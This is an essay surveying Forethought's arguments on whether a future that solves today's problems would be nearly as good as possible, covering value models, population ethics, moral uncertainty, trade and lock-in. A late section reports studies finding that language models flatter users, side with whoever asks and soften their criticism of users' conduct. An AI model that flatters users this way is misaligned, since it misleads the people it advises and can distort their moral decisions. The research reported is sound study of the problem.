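| People who learn, create and love, with ordinary pleasures | Far below what was possible | Good if they get what they want | Excellent |
| Beings that feel very little and want only what they have | Poor | Excellent | Poor |

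A world that had solved today's problems could still be built on a mistaken view of what makes life good, even if nobody living in it felt that anything was missing. If people filled the world with blissful machines, they would have lost nearly everything of value if an objective-list view is true, since on such views things like knowledge and achievement also matter for their own sake. But if hedonism is true and only happiness matters, filling the world with artists and scholars would have wasted resources that could have supported far more happiness.

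Letting people in common-sense utopia choose for themselves, as an easygoing liberal might suggest, would help. Some people would choose bliss and others scholarship, so no single theory would decide how everyone lived. Freedom of choice works less well for beings that don't exist yet, because someone else has to decide what a new digital being will enjoy and want. Parents who could edit their children's desires would face a similar decision, and they might make their children delighted with lives that were, in Forethought's view, "tragically mediocre".

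The strength of Bostrom's replies also depends on which of these theories is true. In a solved world, people who felt useless could presumably alter their brains to stop feeling that way. That would solve the problem if hedonism is true, but if real achievement is one of the things that make a life good, their purposelessness would remain as another fault that nobody noticed. Bostrom's games and traditions therefore matter more on an objective-list view, while his argument for pleasure is strongest if hedonism is true.

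MacAskill and Moorhouse list many other ways a society could go wrong. It might have far too few people, or too many, depending on how the number of lives affects the value of a future. It might ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill the galaxy with happy people who were all alike. It might let whoever reached other stars first keep them, which could leave a few people with nearly all the resources that will ever be available. Even an equal division, which might seem fairer, would give some stars to people who wasted them or used them to do harm.

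They also suggest why common-sense utopia can look closer to perfect than it is. People often believe that one more thing, such as a better job, would make their lives almost ideal, and then want something else once they have it. Someone who lived in common-sense utopia for a while might likewise see room for improvement. But this comparison could mislead, because several of the mistakes above would not cause the dissatisfaction that helps people notice something is wrong.

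### When one mistake spoils the rest

A long list of possible mistakes does not show that any one of them would cost much. Forethought uses a simple model to show how it could. The value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the value is

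V = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄ × *x*₅

Each of the five factors averages 0.5. Because they are independent, the average value of the future is 0.5 to the fifth power, which is 1/32, or about 0.03.

The product is low because one bad score is enough to make it low. Suppose a society scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth. Its average score is 0.82, but its value is 0.1. A society that scored 0.82 on all five would be worth 0.37, nearly four times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a person who has good health, plenty of money and close friends but suffers from severe depression. Although depression is her only problem, her life may be closer to an ordinary one than to the best.

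A best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64 in this model, so a mostly-great future must be worth more than 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures are. The number of factors makes a large difference, because the share would be 50% with one factor, 16% with two and 4% with three. (These shares, and the figures in the table below, are the author's calculation. Forethought's own illustration uses the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48 and would raise the 0.6% to about 1.6%.)

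MacAskill and Moorhouse use this model to explain how most futures could fall far short of the best one even when they look good on most counts. The 0.6% is not a forecast, because nobody knows how many factors there are or how likely a society is to do well on each. The model also leaves out people's efforts to find the best future and bring it about.

The assumption that the five factors are independent is doubtful. A society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably think carefully about wellbeing too, and one ruled by a dictator may do badly on everything. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, the share of mostly-great futures rises to about 13%. That is more than twenty times the share under independence, but such futures would still be uncommon. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures, or below both if success on one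 factor made success on another harder.

| How five factors combine | Average future, as a share of a best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply and are independent | 5% | 0.6% |
| They multiply and all move together | 17% | 13% |
| They add and are independent | 55% | 62% |

The model also has no futures worse than extinction, which has the value 0, though a galaxy full of suffering digital beings would surely be worse than an empty one. If one factor could instead fall anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the average value would be 0. Higher values on the other factors could then make a future worse. If size were one of them, for example, a cruel society would become worse as it grew. Simply letting several factors be negative wouldn't work either, because two terrible mistakes would multiply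 to give a positive value.

The largest change comes from adding the factors instead of multiplying them. When the value of a future is the plain average of the five factors, about 62% of futures are mostly great. Multiplying makes sense when one good is worth little without another, as with a huge population whose members have empty lives. It makes less sense when the goods belong to different people. If a society treats its digital beings badly, its humans can still be happy, and their happiness still has value.

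A world that had solved today's problems could still lose most of its potential value through one mistake that affected nearly everyone. Suppose 99% of all minds are digital, each mind counts equally, and digital minds have lives worth nothing to them while humans have the best lives possible. That society would achieve only 1% of its potential value, although every human in it might believe that all the old problems had been solved.

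## On which ethical views is a world without today's problems good enough?

A society in which 99% of minds have lives worth nothing to them scores 1% only if every mind counts equally and value is a simple sum. The score of common-sense utopia also depends on how we add up value.

Forethought calls an ethical view "easygoing" if many of the likely futures are mostly great according to it, and "fussy" if few are. As a rough guide, a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future is below 1%, assuming that humanity survives but people try no harder than they do now to work out what is best and bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy. If they are wrong, survival might be almost enough for a good long-term future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "Dichotomy" to mean that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero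 value or some particular very high value. This idea would be much more believable on an easygoing view.

### Does it matter how many people there are?

Population ethics compares populations of different sizes. The total view measures a population's value by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so common-sense utopia would be twice as good with twice as many equally happy people. On the average view, the extra people would make no difference. Critical-level views count only wellbeing above some positive level, and variable-value views take both the total and the average into account. The introductory article *Population Ethics* also describes person-affecting views, on which there is no reason to add happy lives for their own sake.

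Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example with ten billion people, all at wellbeing 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view it is never better, because no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2.

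The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any given population of very happy people. But the average view has strange results too. On this view, adding people to a world of terrible suffering would be an improvement if they suffer slightly less than everyone else.

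Common-sense utopia may not be close to perfect on the average view, even though its people are wonderfully happy. Tarsney and Thomas show that this is so if the average includes everyone who has ever lived, including animals and any aliens. Suppose a quadrillion creatures have already lived, with an average wellbeing of 0. Adding a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 10 raises the average to about 0.001, and adding a trillion of them raises it to about 0.01. The larger population therefore does about ten times as much good, as it would on the total view.

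This argument works only if the new population is small compared with the existing population. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the existing population is much larger than the present human population, which is enough to make extinction matter more on the average view. But a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies could have far more members than all the animals that have ever lived on Earth. For futures of that size, the argument works only if there are a great many inhabited worlds elsewhere.

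### Views without a ceiling

On a linear view, putting twice as many resources to equally good use creates twice as much value. Forethought estimates that people could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, if it stayed in the solar system, would use one star out of roughly 10^22.

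A society could also settle every galaxy and still score badly, because some uses of a star may be far better than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the best human experiences seem to be much better than most. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky made a similar claim about a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. In a survey MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what a distant civilisation could do with a star, and they suspect both writers of exaggerating. But if the best use were a hundred times as good as the average one, a society that put every star to average use would score 0.01.

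Common-sense utopia's low score also depends on what is feasible. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, so it can include most of the reachable galaxies only if there is at least a one in 10,000 chance that people will settle them and use them well. Someone who thinks that chance is smaller should compare common-sense utopia with a more modest future. But even if the best feasible future included only a thousand star systems, common-sense utopia would score about 0.001.

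A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has had so far. Moorhouse, in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, warns of a "missing mood" in his and MacAskill's way of measuring, which makes common-sense utopia sound bleaker than it is. Someone with a linear view can be delighted by common-sense utopia and still think that stopping there for good would be a terrible loss.

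### Views with a ceiling

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth far more than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. This support for extreme gambles is one reason to think there is a limit to how good things can get. But whether a limit makes common-sense utopia good enough depends on what the limit applies to.

If the limit applies to the whole universe, it changes very little. Suppose that *x* units of good have a value of

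*x* / (*x* + 1,000,000)

and that other civilisations have already produced a million units. If humanity adds 100 units, it does 99.995 times as much good as if it adds one. The curve flattens eventually, but humanity's contribution is too small for the bend to show. Forethought therefore treats these views as linear in practice. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, so there may well be a vast number of other civilisations. If there are none, this argument fails.

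The limit might instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and let *g* units of good be worth *g*/(*g* + 1), so that common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and nothing is worth more than 1. There are then two ways to include bad things, such as lives of suffering. One is to apply the curve to the good and the bad separately and subtract:

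*g*/(*g* + 1) − *b*/(*b* + 1)

The other is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve. The table shows the author's calculations for five futures, treating every good star system as equal to common-sense utopia and every bad one as equally bad.

| Future | Linear | Limit, good and bad separate | Limit, good and bad together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 10^−22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
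| All 10^22 stars good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All good except one | 1 | just under 0.5 | 1 |
| 99% good, 1% bad | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| A million galaxies of good, a million of bad, and common-sense utopia | 10^−22 | 0 | 0.5 |

On views that count good and bad separately, one bad star out of 10^22 is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. The same share of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such views are also fussy. The views are fussier still if the bad has no limit.

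However, common-sense utopia does well on these views. It scores 0.5 if it has no suffering, and 0.49 if it has a hundredth of a unit of suffering. A society that solved today's problems and stayed at home would therefore score higher than one that settled the universe and let 1% of it go wrong. These scores also use a flawless universe as the standard. If flawless universes are too unlikely to count as feasible, the best feasible future scores less than 1, and common-sense utopia comes closer to it. Views that separate good and bad are therefore fussy mainly about very large futures, so they are a weaker objection to the idea that fixing today's problems is enough.

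MacAskill and Moorhouse accept only one kind of view as easygoing, the kind that subtracts the bad first. On this kind of view, common-sense utopia is good enough, and so is a universe that is 1% bad. But the last row of the table shows a strange result, which they call "scale-tipping". A million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, are together worth no more than extinction. Adding common-sense utopia around just one more star would make the whole universe as good as common-sense utopia alone, which is hard to believe.

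Any view that limits only humanity's contribution has a further problem. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 units if the rest of the universe is empty and nothing otherwise, so the universe ends up with 21 or 10. Plan B is better for the universe, because both plans have a 50% chance of a total of 10, and the other possible total is 21 under plan B but 20 under plan A. But with a limit on humanity's contribution, plan A scores 0.91 and plan B only 0.48, because plan B has a 50% chance of making no difference.

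In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a man called Jon who hears about a landslide. If it is severe, he can save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he can save two and one other will die. Jon hopes it is severe, so that he can save more people. They argue that preferences like Jon's conflict with benevolence, a desire for the world to be better. They leave open whether people may have other good reasons to care about the difference they make.

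These are serious objections to easygoing views, but the other views also have implications that are very hard to accept. Linear views recommend giving up a wonderful world for a 0.001% chance of a better one, and on views that weigh goods and bads separately, something bad at one star can spoil a world of 10^22 stars. Since every option has this kind of problem, the fact that most of them are fussy is weak evidence that the correct view is fussy. Someone who is more confident that common-sense utopia would be a great success than that any of these formulas is right can reasonably keep that belief and wait for a better formula.

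MacAskill has since proposed one himself, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). It starts from the idea that a universe full of copies of one excellent life would be worse than a universe of varied excellent lives. He imagines all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own place on the wheel and the places around it, but extra light adds less and less value where the wheel is already bright. In his simplified version, which has nine cells, copies of a single kind of life are worth less than 6 in total, however many there are, while a world with every kind can approach 9.

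Common-sense utopia has many cultures and great freedom, so it should do better on this view than an equally happy society of copies. But MacAskill thinks that getting close to the upper limit on value would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so a hundred billion people might achieve only a small part of the possible variety. The view is therefore probably still fussy, even though it limits how good a future can be.

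MacAskill's view also has trouble with very bad worlds, which he considers the strongest argument against it. On this view, once there is enough suffering of one kind, more of it hardly counts, so adding an enormous amount of suffering together with one barely happy life could be an improvement. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to treating experience as a map to measure and score at all. MacAskill partly concedes the point, since he allows theorists to choose the distances on the map because they lead to attractive conclusions. The map is then a way of stating beliefs about value and cannot be independent evidence for them.

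### When people are unsure which view is right

A person who finds several of these views plausible could average their scores. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with three views, each with a probability of one third. On all three, the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0.

| Outcome | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
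| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

Common-sense utopia comes out slightly better than a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction, so it barely counts as mostly great. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.8 and the equal probabilities. If the view with no limits were given a probability above 37.5%, common-sense utopia would score less than 0.5.

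The average also depends on the assumption that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The views themselves don't require this, because each sets only the relative values of outcomes within that view. To average them, someone has to choose how to compare value across views.

The choice can change what people should do. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe plan with an ambitious one. The safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible one. The next table is also the author's calculation. It uses the values above and treats the near-best and terrible futures as the best and worst feasible ones.

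| What matters equally on every view | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |

With the first exchange rate, the view that limits only the good determines which plan is better, because on that view the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. The ambitious plan would be worthwhile only if its chance of a terrible future were below about one in 20,000. With the second rate, everything good on that view counts for almost nothing, and the ambitious plan is better.

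Forethought rejects both rates because they depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers learned in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, someone using the first rate would have had to cut the weight she gave to the view with no limits to less than a billionth, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer two other methods. One gives each view the same typical spread of values across outcomes and slightly favours the safe plan. The other relies on finding outcomes on which two views seem to agree and strongly favours the ambitious plan.

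They conclude that the view with no limits should usually get more influence than the simple average gives it, at least in choices between options better than extinction. That would bring common-sense utopia's score below 0.533. But they call such comparisons "very thorny", and their preferred methods give conflicting results, so moral uncertainty is a poor reason to be confident either way about whether a world without today's problems is good enough.

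### Can gambles with extinction measure value?

All these scores depend on gambles between the best feasible future and extinction. Such gambles measure value only if people's rankings of prospects follow certain rules. People must be able to compare any two prospects, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. No prospect may be so good or bad that no odds could outweigh it. Adding the same risk to both prospects must not change which one ranks higher.

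Even when someone follows these rules, the value she gives a future may reflect her attitude to risk as much as how good she thinks that future is. Suppose she thinks the best feasible future would contain ten times as much happiness as common-sense utopia, but would give up a guarantee of common-sense utopia only for a 90% chance of the best future. She then values common-sense utopia at 0.9. Her brother agrees with her about the happiness but is neutral about risk, so he values it at 0.1. An easygoing view and a fussy one can therefore differ because of their attitudes to risk. The sister believes that common-sense utopia would leave nine tenths of the possible happiness still to gain, so it would be a mistake to read her 0.9 as meaning that only a tenth is left.

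Extinction also complicates the test because it would kill everyone alive. People who refuse a 60–40 gamble may be thinking of those deaths, or of how wrong it would be to risk other people's lives, rather than of how good the guaranteed future is. It might help to separate these concerns by imagining that humanity instead dies out peacefully in several centuries, after everyone now alive has had a full life. Some people who reject the original gamble might accept this version.

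Very small probabilities are harder still. Judging whether common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 means comparing it with a one in 10,000 chance of the best feasible future, and few people have reliable intuitions about that. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes that maximising expected value is plausible in many ordinary cases but less so when the risks are extreme and improbable. MacAskill's essay on saturation gives an example in which a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing seems better than a guarantee of the original amount. But someone who accepts that trade 50,000 times ends up with about two chances in 10^22 of an unimaginably large amount and otherwise nothing, which seems terrible even though each trade seemed good. If value has a limit, they can stop trading when more wellbeing no longer adds much.

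Other philosophers doubt that there is a single scale of value. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* draws on Ruth Chang, who thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Common-sense utopia might be on a par with any gamble that gives between a 20% and a 90% chance of the best feasible future, in which case it would have no exact score. The essay also draws on Larry Temkin, who argues that A can be better than B, and B better than C, while C is better than A.

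If Chang or Temkin is right, nobody can show by arithmetic that a society would lose nearly everything by stopping at common-sense utopia. But neither of them gives such a society a reason to ignore new problems. A common-sense utopia with a cruelty that people could easily end is worse than the same world without that cruelty, whatever one thinks about much larger and stranger futures.

### Settling for good enough

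Satisficers think people are required only to make things good enough. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka 2004) distinguishes a version on which nobody has to improve a situation that is already above some fixed level from one on which people must achieve a reasonable share of the best they could do. Common-sense utopia should easily pass the fixed level, but it would not be a reasonable share if it is worth only 0.0001 of the best people could do.

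Hurka finds the fixed level attractive for happiness. If you have had a good lunch, you do nothing wrong by not fetching a free chocolate bar you would enjoy. He finds it much less attractive for achievement. Bach could have reached any ordinary level of achievement with little effort, and it seems wrong to say he then had no reason to develop his talent further. So a satisficer who cares mainly about happiness may be content with common-sense utopia, while one who cares about art and knowledge should want its people to keep trying to do better.

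The usual objection to satisficing is that it allows people to choose something worse for no reason. Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* describes this as the main reason the view is unpopular. If a society could make the future a thousand times better without anyone giving anything up, a satisficer would have to say that it need not do so. Satisficing is more convincing when improvements require large sacrifices or are risky.

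Moorhouse describes a related view that he thinks is coherent, though perhaps harder to defend than it looks. Someone might ask only that her own part of the world go well and that the rest contain nothing morally repugnant. She could then be satisfied with a future that mostly follows other people's values.

Neither she nor the satisficer could stop work once today's problems were solved. If a new disease appeared in 2300, or a company created digital beings with miserable lives, some lives would fall below the required level again. On Hurka's account of the fixed level, people would then have to do everything they could until the situation was good enough. Satisficing therefore supports solving each serious problem as it arises, but not searching for the best possible future.

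### Making people happy or making happy people

On linear views, the largest fault of common-sense utopia is that it is too small. This is not a fault on person-affecting views, because if there is no reason to create happy people for their own sake, leaving galaxies empty is no loss.

Which future problems matter depends on the version of the view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who exist now, although Bostrom warns in his post about the paper that a complete answer would have to include other factors. On that strict version, a problem in the year 3000 matters only if some of today's people are still alive then, which they might be if AI cured ageing.

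Most people would also want to count whoever will be alive in 3000. This is difficult because large decisions change who is born. A major policy on AI would affect where people live and whom they meet, and after a few centuries the population might consist entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed. If the policy left them a ruined planet, it would not have made them worse off, as long as their lives were worth living. But leaving them one still seems wrong. Someone who agrees needs a version of the view on which it matters how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. She can then want society to solve all their serious problems without seeing a need for more people to exist.

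### Ending suffering

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, so removing problems could be nearly the whole aim. But the problems would include the suffering of farmed animals, wild animals and digital beings, as well as the problems most people now recognize. Forethought observes that on some of these views, settling other stars at all might be a catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to leave most of the universe empty.

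The strictest suffering-focused view, on which only suffering counts, doesn't fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale. An empty world contains no suffering, so no future can be better than extinction and there is nothing to place at 1. Many people consider that implication about extinction a decisive objection to the strict view. On milder versions, happiness also counts, but suffering counts for much more, or some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh.

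A milder suffering-focused view can rank common-sense utopia very highly because it has so little suffering, but the ranking also depends on how long that lasts. If the same society could one day run trillions of digital minds in misery, through cruelty, carelessness or war, curing today's diseases would have dealt with only a small part of the suffering that needed to be prevented.

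## Would later generations or wiser AI correct what was missed?

Solving present problems might be enough for now if later generations, advised by far better AI, would notice what was missed. People today don't need to settle what a good future is if somebody else eventually will. For example, a society that had cured today's diseases could still deal with the suffering of digital minds later, once it began running them.

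For later correction to work, people or AI systems must find out what is good, enough of them must want it, and they must still have the power to bring it about. If each step had a 70% chance, given that the earlier steps had happened, all three would happen only about a third of the time.

The hope is still reasonable, because people often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Such arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought that a surviving humanity would achieve, on average, less than 1% of what it could, and he now puts the figure at 5–10%.

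### Agreeing about what is good

Nearly everyone thinks health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while wanting very different futures. Forethought imagines two people who each list the improvements they want, in order. Both lists start with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, and they may match for many items after that. Eventually they diverge, and one person's next step may rule out the other's best future. Present problems are at the top of both lists, so agreement about them is weak evidence of agreement about the rest.

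People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, when the American government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

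The best evidence for optimism is the record of moral progress. Over the last few centuries, most countries have abolished slavery and given women more rights, and democracy has become so widely admired that even dictatorships claim to practise it. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can easily explain this progress. On their view, people learned more and reasoned better, and so gradually came to accept better arguments. Superintelligence should then speed up moral progress, since it could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning behind many moral disagreements. Even aliens and AI systems might reach the same conclusions as humans.

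Forethought suggests other explanations for apparent moral progress. Liberal values may have spread because of who won the Second World War and the Cold War. They may also have helped industrial economies to grow, an advantage they could lose once human labour has no economic value. Modern people are also likely to think values have improved because they judge by modern values. Some changes may have been for the worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and someone who wants there to be many happy people could see the fall in family size as a great loss.

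Many past reforms also depended on victims who protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that, and a company could design digital beings that never complain. Past reforms are therefore a weaker guide to whether wrongs against these groups will be corrected. They are still useful evidence, because many British abolitionists campaigned for people they had never met. Some people now campaign for chickens, though with less success.

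Agreement is less likely if moral realism is false. Forethought focuses on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on what each person would want, perhaps after ideal reflection. People could reflect in different ways, for instance by trusting their first intuitions more or less. Even two people who decided to create as much happiness as possible might disagree about what to build. They would have to choose from an immense range of possible minds and experiences. Nobody has ever had most of these experiences, and shared human preferences would help them little in choosing.

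This is a strong argument if a near-best future requires getting the details right. On easygoing views, rough agreement would do.

### Wanting it enough to act

People who know what is right may still not do it. For example, many believe they should give more to charity but don't. Some philosophers think that sincere moral beliefs always motivate people to some extent, but if they do, people have a reason to avoid arguments that might persuade them to make sacrifices. Forethought adds that an argument might convince someone after a million years of thought but not move her today, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

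Great wealth might make people more generous. A twentieth house adds little to its owner's happiness, so someone with even a weak wish to help others might eventually spend nearly all of any extra money on doing so. But this has not happened yet. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting twice as many years of bliss or more galaxies than a rival.

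Self-interest might produce a good future even if nobody aims at one. Adam Smith's butcher and baker fed the town while trying to earn a living. Self-interest has made humanity far richer, and it could do so again. But Smith's butcher and baker served customers who could pay them, whereas beings who don't exist yet can't pay anyone to create them or to give them good lives.

### Trading instead of agreeing

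People with different values can sometimes all get most of what they want by trading. For example, if most people cared little about digital beings, a minority who cared a lot could pay the others to treat those beings well. Forethought considers trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of possible futures would be that good. Trade could work even if only a small minority wanted to do what is best.

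The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes an especially attractive bargain over how to divide resources between two kinds of values. "Mundane" values, such as raising children, seeing friends and protecting sacred places, are mostly about Earth and the near future. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, apply equally to distant galaxies and the far future, where nearly all the resources are. If Earth and its surroundings were devoted to mundane values and the rest to exotic values, both kinds could be about 99% satisfied.

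Suppose 1% of all resources are near Earth. One group gets 99% of what it wants from those resources and 1% from everything else, while the other values all resources equally. The table shows how much each group gets of what it wants.

| Division | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of the near resources and half of the distant ones | 50% | 50% |
| The first gets the near resources, the second the distant ones | 99% | 99% |
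| The same, but the first group now values all resources equally | 1% | 99% |

In the last row, the two groups gain nothing from trade because they want the same things. Whatever one gains the other loses, so their shares always add up to 100%. This could easily happen, for example, if people tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, compete for status by owning galaxies, or come to care about minds that live far away. The essay gives something like stratified utopia only about a 5% chance.

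Groups that want the same resources can sometimes share them. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they could create people who have both. But similar values can be harder to combine than different ones. Two people who worship different gods may find no single act of worship that satisfies both, though either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

Sharing is hardest when each group has its own exact idea of the best use for every star. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, they will make up about 1% of the people who want ever more resources. If these altruists controlled 1% of the galaxies and gained nothing from trade, the future would be only about 1% as good as they thought possible.

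Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he is worse off than if he had never dealt with her. Even rare threats could be disastrous if the same resources can produce more suffering than happiness. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the rest well, and each unit spent on threats did 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good, the total value would be 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than extinction.

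Forethought has not studied threats closely, and says people hesitate to publish on the subject because doing so might encourage threats. It is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented them. Trade would also fail if a few people held all the power and none had the right values, or if a majority banned things that only a minority cared about.

### Handing the question to AI

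People might prefer to ask a superintelligence what to do. Bostrom has compared even the best human philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", and AI may become much better at philosophy than humans. Some people would go beyond asking for advice. Under a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

Developers can train AI to prove theorems because a computer can check the proofs. Training AI to reason well about ethics is harder because, as Moorhouse notes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so developers lack the same kind of evidence to train on. He thinks it is reasonable to worry that AI will learn something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear.

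People can test an adviser for some faults without knowing the right answers. A trustworthy adviser should notice the considerations that matter, and should reach the same verdict when only irrelevant details change or a different person asks.

Recent models do fairly well at noticing moral considerations. *MoReBench* (2025) scored them on 1,000 moral scenarios against more than 23,000 expert-approved criteria. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did, which is worrying if we expect wisdom to come with general ability. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark underrated the models because it compared their ordinary answers with philosophers' lists of everything a good analysis might mention. When the models wrote lists too, three leading ones covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, up from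 68–72%.

But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, covered 86%. Listing considerations seems to be easy, and weighing them may be harder. The models also raised more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' lists as the philosophers raised that were missing from the models' lists. That is encouraging, because people would want a wiser AI to see what experts had missed. But a count doesn't separate deep insights from trivial ones, and there is no answer key for telling them apart.

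The evidence on consistency is worse. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested whether models side with whoever is asking. They took 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum and had four models judge each one twice, once from each side. For example, one version comes from a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the other comes from the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to go. Forum users had blamed only one side in each conflict, but DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82% of the pairs in the version for software developers and in 43% on the public website. Across all the models and several kinds of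 flattery, though, the public versions generally flattered users more. Most researchers test the developer versions, so they may underestimate how much flattery the public gets.

A model may also be able to judge conduct more harshly than its reply to the user suggests. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared what models told users with the models' separate assessments of the same conduct, and found that the replies often softened or left out criticism. This can affect what people do. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites research in which flattering answers changed users' moral decisions even though the models claimed to be neutral.

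Developers can probably make models flatter users less, because their own training methods cause much of the flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training. The model validated 5% of the people whom forum users had judged to be at fault before its developers trained it on example answers, and 62% afterwards. The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favour one answer over another. It lowered the figure to about 52%, although many people blame this stage for flattery.

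None of these models is a superintelligence, and a better one might pass every test. But if an AI reasoned very well and still tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, that tendency would be harder to detect. People could also choose an adviser that shares their assumptions, as politicians do now. It therefore seems much safer to ask AI for moral arguments, which people can examine and reject, than to let it act on its own conclusions.

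### How early choices could last

Later generations can correct a mistake only if they still have the power to do so. In the past, rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, and inventions or invaders upset the existing order. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that advanced AI could remove many of these sources of change.

A government that dominated the world could train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it control of robot police and soldiers. It could keep copies of the AI in many places, so that nobody could destroy them all. It could also periodically reload the original AI to check that later versions had not drifted, as if the American Supreme Court could consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent.

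Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, he could have filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. A ruler could also design a population that loved him, so he wouldn't need to spy on it. Well-meaning people could do something similar by creating children or digital beings who shared their moral views. Society would then lose the newcomers who might have seen its mistakes. Some people might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party.

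The first division of resources in space could be permanent. The distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever reached it first could keep it. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

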